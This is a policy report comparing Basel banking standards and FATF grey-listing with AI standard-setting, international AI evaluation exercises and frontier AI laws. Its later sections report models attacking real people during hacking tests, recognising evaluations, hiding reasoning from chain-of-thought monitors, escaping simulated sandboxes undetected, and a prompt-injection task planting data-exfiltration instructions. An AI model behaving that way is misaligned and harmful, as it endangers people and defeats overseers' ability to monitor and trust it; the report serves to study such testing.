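In December 2017 the committee agreed to limit how much capital banks could save by using their own models. Under this limit, called the *output floor*, a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. If we treat the Basel I weights as the standard ones, the floor for the bank in the example would be €29 billion, so the bank would need about €2.3 billion in capital instead of €2.1 billion.

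Members were to start applying the reforms in January 2022. After the outbreak of Covid-19 the committee postponed this to January 2023, with the floor reaching its full level in 2028. Progress since then has been uneven:

| Jurisdiction | Position |
|---|---|
| Australia | Applied the main reforms from January 2023 |
| Canada | Started in 2023, then stopped raising the floor in 2025, at 67.5 per cent |
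| China | Started in January 2024 |
| Japan | Started in March 2024 for its internationally active banks |
| Switzerland | Started in January 2025 |
| European Union | Started in January 2025, but postponed the part on trading risk to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Due to start in January 2027 |
| United States | Proposed rules in 2023, met strong opposition from banks, and was working on a lighter version in 2026 |

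From 2023, American delay gave other countries a reason to wait. The EU postponed its trading rules because its banks would otherwise have faced stricter requirements than their American competitors, and the British regulator cited uncertainty about the American plans as a reason for its own postponement. American pressure had brought other countries into line in 1988, but the committee cannot make the United States go first.

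### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 governments set up the FATF in 1989. Its 40 Recommendations cover, among other things, which acts countries should make crimes, how banks should identify their customers, and what the authorities should know about who owns a company. Like the Basel standards, they are not binding. The FATF has about 40 members, but regional bodies apply the same Recommendations elsewhere, so more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them.

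In a *mutual evaluation*, assessors from other countries read a country's laws, then visit for about two weeks to interview officials, police, prosecutors and banks. They grade the country on each Recommendation. Since 2013 they have also graded it on eleven results, such as whether it convicts money launderers and confiscates their profits. So the FATF's assessors, unlike Basel's, try to judge whether the rules work. The members discuss the assessors' report at a plenary meeting before the FATF publishes it.

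A country that does badly usually gets a year to improve. If it hasn't improved enough, the FATF can negotiate an action plan with its government and put it on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. For countries on the much shorter "black list", which has included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, the FATF asks other countries to require extra checks or take countermeasures. It does not ask anyone to stop doing business with a grey-listed country, but some banks cut back because checking customers there costs more and a mistake could bring a fine from their own regulator.

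A 2021 evaluation found South Africa deficient on 20 of the 40 Recommendations. In December 2022 its parliament passed a single act amending five laws, which closed most of the gaps on paper. The FATF still listed the country in February 2023 because South Africa had not shown that its authorities were using their powers, for example in complex money-laundering cases. The country left the list in October 2025, after more than two years of work on the action plan.

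### What listing does

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 how grey-listing affects capital inflows, using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Listed countries differ from others in many ways that also matter to investors, so Kida and Paetzold used an algorithm to search a large number of country characteristics for those that best predicted either capital flows or listing, and held these constant. They found that capital inflows were lower by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average when a country was on the list.

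This effect is very large, and there are reasons to doubt its size. Only some of the 89 countries were ever listed, so a few bad cases could strongly influence the average. Governments that fall short of the FATF's standards often have other troubles, such as political crises, which also frighten investors and which statistical controls capture poorly. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect in 2016, using records of international bank payments. The number of payments a country received from abroad fell by up to 10 per cent after listing, while the number it sent did not clearly change. A study of 126 countries by Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found no general effect on capital flows. Together, the studies make it likely that some countries lose some business, but they don't support a single figure.

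The evidence on law-making is more consistent. In 2019 the political scientist Julia Morse compared how quickly countries criminalised terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standards. Listed countries did so faster than similar unlisted countries, and the effect was stronger for those that depended more on international finance. She attributes this to banks and investors who treat the list as information about risk. Countries may also act to avoid being listed, as the timing of South Africa's five amendments suggests. If so, comparing listed with unlisted countries would understate the list's influence.

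A law can still make little difference to what people do. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company without revealing its owner, in an experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They wrote to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in over 180 countries. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper proof of identity, although the FATF's standards called for it. Firms in well-known tax havens were stricter than those in many rich countries, including the United States. Several of those havens had been on an earlier FATF list in 2000 and 2001, so the pressure may have changed practice there as well as law.

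The FATF itself reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that most still had poor results in practice. Critics such as Ronald Pol add that nobody has shown a large reduction in money laundering itself. Reductions are hard to measure because successful launderers don't appear in statistics.

The FATF has put members as well as outsiders on its grey list, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. It has never listed the United States, although its assessors gave the country the lowest grade in 2016 on knowing who owns companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from it. Banks could hardly stop dealing with the country that issues the dollar, so listing it would do little except make the list less credible.

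### The international committee on AI standards

Several writers have proposed a Basel-style committee of AI regulators, and the G7 has a soft-law reporting framework that AI companies can join. The committees that already write AI standards work differently from both. The oldest is SC 42, a joint committee that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain, which have one vote each and send experts from companies, universities and elsewhere. Basel delegates supervise banks at home and can help carry out what their committee agreed, but SC 42 experts usually lack that kind of authority. ISO and the IEC also do not grade countries on whether they use the standards. The pressure to adopt them falls on companies, whose customers may ask for a certificate.

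SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and sets out how an organisation should manage its work with AI. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) explains that the standard applies to the organisation's management, not to any particular AI system, so a certificate doesn't mean that the company's products comply with the EU's AI Act.

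The European Commission decided that companies could not even use ISO/IEC 42001 to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. It told the EU's ombudsman in February 2026 that there were "foundational differences in the understanding of the concept of 'risk'". In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a lost contract is a risk. In the AI Act, it is the likelihood and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage its risks well by ISO's definition while leaving the public exposed to harm. By rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose and writing its own standard, Europe also showed how far a government can go in ignoring a soft-law text without breaking any commitment.

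### The European standards

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the Commission has requested and later accepted. Companies need not use one, but if they do, authorities presume that they meet the legal requirement it covers. This is called the *presumption of conformity*. A company that uses its own method has to prove that the method is good enough, so most would choose the standard.

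*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how these standards are made. The European Commission sends a request that names the legal provisions and sets a deadline. Working groups write the text, and an annex matches each requirement to the provision it supports. National standards bodies then comment in a public enquiry and hold a formal vote. The Commission assesses the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts only after this citation.

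For AI, the work belongs to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC created in June 2021. It has missed every deadline so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and the committee's own newsletters give most of the dates:

| Step | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk AI systems ready | April 2025, then August 2025 | One in force in October 2026, the others still in development |
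| Drafts open to public comment | Summer 2025 | Quality management draft submitted in October 2025 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |

The one finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. They had published it by the end of July, when their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it a fundamental step towards compliance. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, counts 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development, but the published ones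 include several background reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

Parliament and the member states gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the rules for high-risk AI in May 2026. Standards normally follow a law and help people comply with it, but here their lateness contributed to the delay of the law. Companies had been pressing for this. White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* reports that in 2026 some European organisations were arguing that they could not comply effectively without the promised standards.

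### Why the European standards are late

The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, so the experts began writing standards for a law that could still change. By February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials had read all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. In April, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, warned readers to expect delays. The Commission revised its request in June 2025 to match the final Act.

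AI is also difficult to standardise. A standard needs a test that two laboratories can run with about the same result, but Bisconti and Galisai explain that the same AI model can give different answers to the same question, and that a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. They propose that standards should define how much variation is acceptable and require laboratories to report it. At a 2026 conference on AI standards that White covered, Luis Aranda, an OECD economist, said that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good". JTC 21 also has to write for every sector at once, and an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want general standards to fix the methods and separate standards for each sector to set the thresholds. This is sensible, but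 it requires a second round of drafting.

Consensus takes time even on easier subjects. The Commission says a European standard takes six years on average, and in October 2026 it proposed changes to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). By that measure, JTC 21 has not been slow, and its original two-year deadline was unrealistic. The first standard came out five years after the committee was founded and three years after the request.

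ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes emergency measures that the board supervising JTC 21 took in September and October 2025. The board postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, allowed publication without a formal vote if the public enquiry vote was positive, and asked for small groups of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. Some of the other experts objected, and the chair drew up a plan to address their concerns. The measures save months but reduce the consensus that gives a standard its authority.

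The Commission could also write "common specifications" itself if the standards were missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### Which of these texts deal with frontier models

EN 18286 is mainly for organisations that sell or put into service high-risk AI systems, such as software for sorting job applications, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. A frontier model can be a component of such a system, but the standard does not cover how to test whether the model can help somebody build a weapon. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points their developers to the EU's code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

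SC 42's work is closer to the subject. In late 2025 it was working on technical specifications for testing the quality of text generators and for *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It was also drafting a framework for reporting incidents and guidance on the risks of generative AI, and planned to add terms for AI agents to its vocabulary. None of these projects is specifically about the most capable models, and several are guidance with no requirements to check a company against.

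*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the international risk standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. The standards date from before general-purpose models became common, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. The standards rarely mention testing by outsiders, and the general ones do not explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents. Most of the company frameworks cover at least one of these two topics.

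The companies' frameworks have weaknesses that the standards could remedy. Companies often don't explain how they define risk, why they chose a threshold, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. A standard would also make them use the same terms. Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to combine the frameworks with existing standards. Several of them work for standards bodies or on standards projects, so they may be optimistic about how quickly that could happen, but the gaps they list in both are specific and easy to check against the documents.

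### Who gets to write the standards

More than a hundred jurisdictions have adopted the Basel standards to some degree, but only 28 have a seat on the committee, up from 13 before the financial crisis. Ortino argues that the committee did not consult non-members, most of them developing countries, and that the standards suited the advanced banking systems of the members who in practice wrote them. Poorer countries then adopted them half-heartedly, partly because full adoption was too expensive. In 2009 the committee admitted large emerging economies such as Brazil, China and India, which partly answers the objection. But a small group can agree more easily, and the original members held most of the world's international banking business.

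Ortino also thinks that secrecy let large banks and their associations steer the committee. In a 2012 study of the Basel II negotiations, Kevin Young found that banks had excellent access to the regulators but often failed to get what they asked for. Both can be true, because regulators who reject particular demands may still share the banks' general view of how risk works. That shared view probably had more influence on the decision to trust banks' own models than any one lobbying campaign did.

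The dispute in JTC 21 is about who its members are. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of business lobbying. Of the 143 members it examined, 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies, 16 per cent came from universities and 9 per cent from civil society. The European Commission cites a questionnaire among the committee's experts in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half.

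An outsider can't tell which figure is more accurate. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the rules forbid participants from identifying one another. The questionnaire left out experts who didn't respond, and an expert counted as "independent" may have corporate clients. The Commission admits that it has no official statistics.

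The Commission also defends the role of industry, on the grounds that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes specialists, many of whom work for companies, and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good argument for a standard on how to log a system's outputs, but a weaker one for choices such as how much bias a recruitment tool may show, on which engineers have no special authority. The EU funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms to take part. Their grants average from €366,000 to €1.65 million a year each and cover all their work on standards. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the group that wrote EN 18286, and the consumer body ANEC contributed to that standard from the start. Even so, the Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make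 it hard for such organisations to keep up.

Secrecy matters more in JTC 21 than in most standards committees because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public must have access to them. The Commission maintains that agendas, minutes and drafts can stay confidential because a draft is not law until the Official Journal cites it. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In May 2026 she told the Commission that she still saw important issues to address in the transparency of the process, and in November she asked it to act (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). For now, people outside the committee can comment only during the public enquiry, after the working group has agreed on a text.

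## Whether two countries' tests of the same model agree

Reference levels, mutual recognition and soft-law standards all depend on competent testers getting about the same result from the same model. Suppose countries A and B agree that a model needs extra safeguards if it can solve more than half of a set of hacking tasks. A's testers find that a model solves 40 per cent of them, but B's find that it solves 60 per cent. Reviewers can't tell whether A has broken the agreement or just tested differently, and B has no reason to accept A's results. Chemical regulators can accept foreign data because the laboratories producing it follow the same OECD methods as their own.

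Countries can use the same tests under different laws. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website, argues that common tests would make it cheaper for companies to operate across borders even if some governments required the tests and others left them voluntary.

Since 2024, the testing network has been checking whether its members' results agree, and it has published three joint exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied who does what in these exercises and found none after the third.

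### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested the openly downloadable model Llama-3.1 405B. They used *benchmarks* (fixed sets of questions with known answers), including GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore's score was still about five points below Britain's and more than six below the American one.

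The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to output parsing, which is how the testing software finds the final answer in the model's text, and to the limit on the length of that text. If the software looks in the wrong place, or the limit cuts the model off mid-calculation, a problem the model can solve is marked wrong. After the teams aligned both, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent.

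Nobody sets a legal pass mark for school maths, but the scores show what would happen if somebody did:

| Institute | Score (%) | Pass mark of 92% | Pass mark of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, first result | 89.9 | Fail | Fail |
| Singapore, corrected | 96.2 | Pass | Pass |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | Pass | Fail |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | Pass | Pass |

With a pass mark of 92 per cent, the same model would have passed in Britain and the United States and failed in Singapore. Singapore had little chance of noticing the problem on its own, because its score of 89.9 per cent was plausible. After the correction, all three countries would have passed the model at 92 per cent, but at 95 per cent Britain would have failed it and the other two would have passed it. The British and American ranges still don't overlap, so some small difference in method probably remained. A pass mark is therefore reliable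 only if it is at least a few points away from the scores that models get.

Debugging did not close the gap between the teams' scores on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The Americans scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. Britain and Singapore had given it basic instructions, while the Americans had spent extra time writing more precise ones and had let it reason before answering. None of the three had made a mistake. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to the best the model can do. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, the model would have appeared most dangerous to the institute that put the most effort into testing it.

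The members said both tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart, and that they had chosen them to learn how to test together. Tests of dangerous abilities are longer and have more settings that testers can choose differently, so two countries' results would probably differ more than they did in the pilot.

### Tests in several languages and tests of agents

In February 2025, members tested models in ten languages. Singapore wrote the scoring guide and ran all the tests on its own platform, and other members scored the answers in languages they knew. In Kiswahili, models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

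The July 2025 exercise tested agents working with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking. The United States did not participate.

For the first part, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send somebody's private data to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real harm. Human reviewers judged that the larger model handled 46 per cent of tasks safely on average, and the smaller one 23 per cent. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to work the tools, so these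 percentages don't measure danger alone.

Two other models graded the same behaviour. One gave a different verdict from the human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. On a set of 156 tasks, that is about 23 to 64 different verdicts. The models were usually more lenient than the reviewers, and in one case classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

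Human reviewers also disagreed about whether the agent could send a patient's data to a doctor without first removing the patient's name. Better software won't settle this, because the disagreement is about what the agent should do. Regulators could resolve it only by agreeing on the right answer to each task before the test, which Seah and colleagues recommend for ambiguous tasks.

The exercise measured whether people and models score the same behaviour alike. Apart from some French and Korean variations, it did not show whether two countries that ran the tests separately would see the same behaviour. The hacking part came closer to testing this. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-source models on 119 tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, starting from common settings. Each then changed some of the settings to see the effect.

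Most changes made little difference. Changing the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect. Doubling the amount of text the agents could produce barely helped, because nearly all the tasks they solved took less than half of the original allowance. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt one model but not the other. The choice of benchmark mattered most, since both models did far worse on Cybench. These findings are encouraging, but the models were weak hackers by current standards, and a stronger agent can make better use of a larger allowance.

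How testers count repeated attempts matters much more. Each agent tried every task ten times, and on Intercode one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a task each time it tries. A tester who reports the average gives it 20 per cent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is much higher:

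1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89, or 89 per cent

Two institutes could run identical tests and publish 20 and 89 per cent, if one reports the model's average success rate per attempt and the other reports the chance that it succeeds at least once in several attempts. The average is more useful to a customer who wants a reliable tool, but the higher figure is the right one for a regulator worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

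The Singaporean and Korean institutes followed up on the leaks in a smaller exercise of their own, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They gave agents 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee, and looked for five kinds of leak. Human and automated graders could again reach different verdicts because they interpreted a task and its context differently.

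Not every member has shown that it can run such tests. According to Adan and colleagues, the countries that led each exercise also ran the models, and Kenya and Canada have no documented run in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks in 2025, but Singapore ran them. It is unclear from the documents whether Kenya and Canada lacked the means or chose other work, and nobody yet knows whether their results would match Britain's.

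### What the members have agreed on

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and agreed on eight points, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sets out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are sensible and general: testers should decide what they want to measure before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and consider different languages. NIST (2026) noted that the consensus reflected much of the American centre's work, including its draft guidance on benchmarks.

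In July 2026 the network, which now abbreviates its name to NAAIMES, completed its first detailed guidance. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for independent testers who use existing tests with automatic scoring. It recommends that they:

- record the exact model version, the company that hosts it, the temperature, and whether the model's safeguards were on or off;
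- run each question several times and report the uncertainty;
- check an AI judge's scores against human scores on a sample;
- keep full logs of what the model received and produced.

NAAIMES also covers the common mistake of adjusting the instructions until a model does well, then reporting its score on the same questions. This inflates the result. NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final score. On a small benchmark this leaves very few questions. With Cybench's 40 tasks, the final score would depend on 8 to 12 tasks, and each would move it by 8 to 13 percentage points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more.

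The guidance would have made the pilot's maths gap easier to find, but it would not have prevented it, because testers have to record their settings and still choose their own. The OECD's chemical guidelines go further and prescribe the method. The AI guidance is looser because NAAIMES wants everyone to score answers in the same way but accepts that testers may need to give different models different instructions to find out what each can do.

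The guidance's omissions matter more for safety rules. It does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of agents, safeguards and how a model tends to behave, as well as studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Those are most of the tests a regulator of frontier AI would want.

Several questions remain open, including how testers should spend a limited budget and how to test a whole product rather than just the model inside it. Network members have since published separate papers on some of them. The French institute, for instance, recommends that testers first ask what decision a test will inform, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network plans to focus on agents next.

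### Why careful testers can still disagree

Better records don't help much when the testers put in different amounts of effort. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, by improving its instructions, giving it tools or allowing it more time. Suppose A's team spends two days trying to get a model to break into a practice network and fails, while B's team spends two weeks and succeeds. Both teams report honestly, but B's success proves that the model has the ability, so A's failure shows only that two days were not enough. Testers have not agreed how much effort is enough to conclude that a model can't do something.

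Countries also differ in their access to models. The US government has voluntary agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, while the British institute's access came into doubt in September 2026. A tester without early access has to use the public version, which may refuse dangerous requests that an earlier version without safeguards would carry out. The public version may also vary between hosting companies, because some compress the model to save money or let it read less text at once, which can change its scores.

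Testing conditions can also change for good reasons. In 2026 the British institute gave agents internet access during hacking tests, as a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people outside the test. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work. That was the right decision, but the institute's later results may not be comparable with its earlier ones, or with those of an institute that still allows open access.

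Two institutes may also disagree about how to score a model that suspects it is being tested. In the British incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people and often reasoned, without good grounds, that they were part of a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers still count such behaviour as evidence of a real fault. An institute that excused it would score the same log as harmless.

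A model might also behave better because it suspects a test. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the British institute's latest findings. Testers can see this in the reasoning a model writes down as it works. NAAIMES advises them to report it, but warns that a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and that nobody has a reliable way to measure such unwritten recognition.

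This written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the British institute had expected. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so it's unclear how often models do it in normal use.

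The institute also told models to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This figure leaves out the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. Including them gives a very different number:

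0.36 × 0.45 = 0.16, or 16 per cent

Both figures are correct. The first describes what the model can do when it tries, and the second describes how often it did so in this test. If an agreement mentioned only "the escape rate", one country could report 45 per cent and another 16 per cent.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that improving the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, also makes the model better at reasoning without writing anything down. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they get more capable.

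Two institutes can get the same result and both be wrong. If a model detects the test in both London and Singapore and behaves well each time, the results will match even if it behaves worse outside the tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the same laboratory test all over Europe, and the cheating came to light only after university researchers measured them on the road. The closest equivalent to those road measurements for AI is to check how models behave in real use, which testing institutes seldom see.

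### Which results another country could accept

Suppose country A sends country B its results on a frontier model. On the evidence so far, B could treat them roughly as follows:

| A's result | Could B accept it today? |
|---|---|
| Score on a benchmark with fixed answers | Yes, if A also sends the code, logs and exact model version, and the score is not close to a pass mark |
| A recorded success at a dangerous task | Yes, after reading the log or repeating the run |
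| Score from an AI judge | Only if people in B have checked a sample |
| Failure to find a dangerous ability | No, but B can give it some weight if it knows how hard A tried and what access it had |
| Good behaviour during a test | No |
| A conclusion that the model is safe enough | No |

The first row is the closest to chemical test data, because B accepts a measurement and interprets it for itself. But such scores are weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous, and they soon go out of date because models become too capable for the tests.

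The second row is more useful. B's experts don't have to trust A's methods to see from a log that an agent broke into a network. They do have to rule out that the model exploited a flaw in the test, though, for example by finding the solution in a file somebody left there. But the most important logs are also the most sensitive. Canada's institute argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) that testers should be as open as possible but hold back details that could help somebody build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. B would then need staff with security clearance, or would have to take A's word for it.

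A regulator needs the last three rows before it can approve a model, and the members have no common method for any of them. B can act on a warning from A today, but it would still have to run its own tests before relying on A's reassurance.

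## Which of these routes frontier AI rules already follow

No government accepts another's judgement that a frontier model is safe, and the testing network has not agreed on how to make that judgement. Still, by December 2026 the EU, South Korea and three American states had passed laws aimed at frontier developers. These laws have a good deal in common, although no international body coordinated them.

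### The binding rules

The EU's rules reach furthest. Since August 2025, companies anywhere in the world that offer a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to keep technical documentation and a copyright policy. If the model's training took at least 10^25 operations, or the European AI Office designates the model, the developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attackers. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test the model itself, order a company to withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, it did not postpone these duties.

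The AI Act describes each duty in a line or two. The details are in the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in August 2025. A company can sign the code or show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Most of the large American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The code requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models. According to CSIS, a developer can skip this evaluation if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

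California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). (CSIS gives January 2027, which is when the state's annual reports on incidents begin.) A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, and send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. That last duty covers unreleased models, like the one that got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

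New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register by then with an office in the state's financial regulator, and that the attorney general set up an enforcement unit in November. The legislature first passed its own version, then replaced it with a text much closer to California's law. According to the bill published by the New York State Senate, both laws include the statement that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers" taking due care. But New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours against California's 15 days.

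Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which requires developers to use an independent evaluator, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Legislators in California and New York included the same requirement in their bills but removed it after opposition from industry.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A developer whose model passes 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

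The US federal government has no comparable law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that told agencies to design a voluntary testing framework. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part of it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Companies also have agreements with the American testing centre.

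The administration is more willing to use its existing powers. CSIS reports that ten days after the order, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The administration also wants to get rid of the state laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them with a lighter national law.

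The state and European rules resemble each other partly because the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, supported an earlier California bill and then chaired the group that wrote the EU code's part on reducing risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University vice-chaired another of the code's groups and co-wrote the report on which California based SB 53. The same few companies also lobbied everywhere. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the EU code and companies' voluntary commitments, and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk reduction. A soft-law committee might have produced a similar list, but outsiders could at least have examined its membership. CSIS notes that poorer countries had no say in the process.

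Companies may also follow the EU's code outside Europe even if no other government adopts it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report that researchers disagree about this. Some expect companies to write thorough documents for European customers and thin ones for everybody else, because they can do this without changing the model. Others point out that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a company that signs would find it expensive to build a less safe version for other markets. The second argument seems stronger for safeguards built into a model during training than for incident reports, which a company can easily send to one government and not another.

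### Which models the rules cover

All the laws use training compute to pick out frontier models, but they disagree about the amount.

| Rules | Training compute | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU, basic duties | 10^23 operations | The model must be general-purpose |
| EU, heaviest duties | 10^25 | The AI Office can also designate a smaller model |
| California | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the duty to publish a framework |
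| New York | More than 10^26 | The same revenue test, and the model must have some connection to New York |
| South Korea | 10^26 | The model must also be among the most advanced and could widely affect people's safety or rights |
| US federal framework | None | Hacking ability on a classified test; voluntary |

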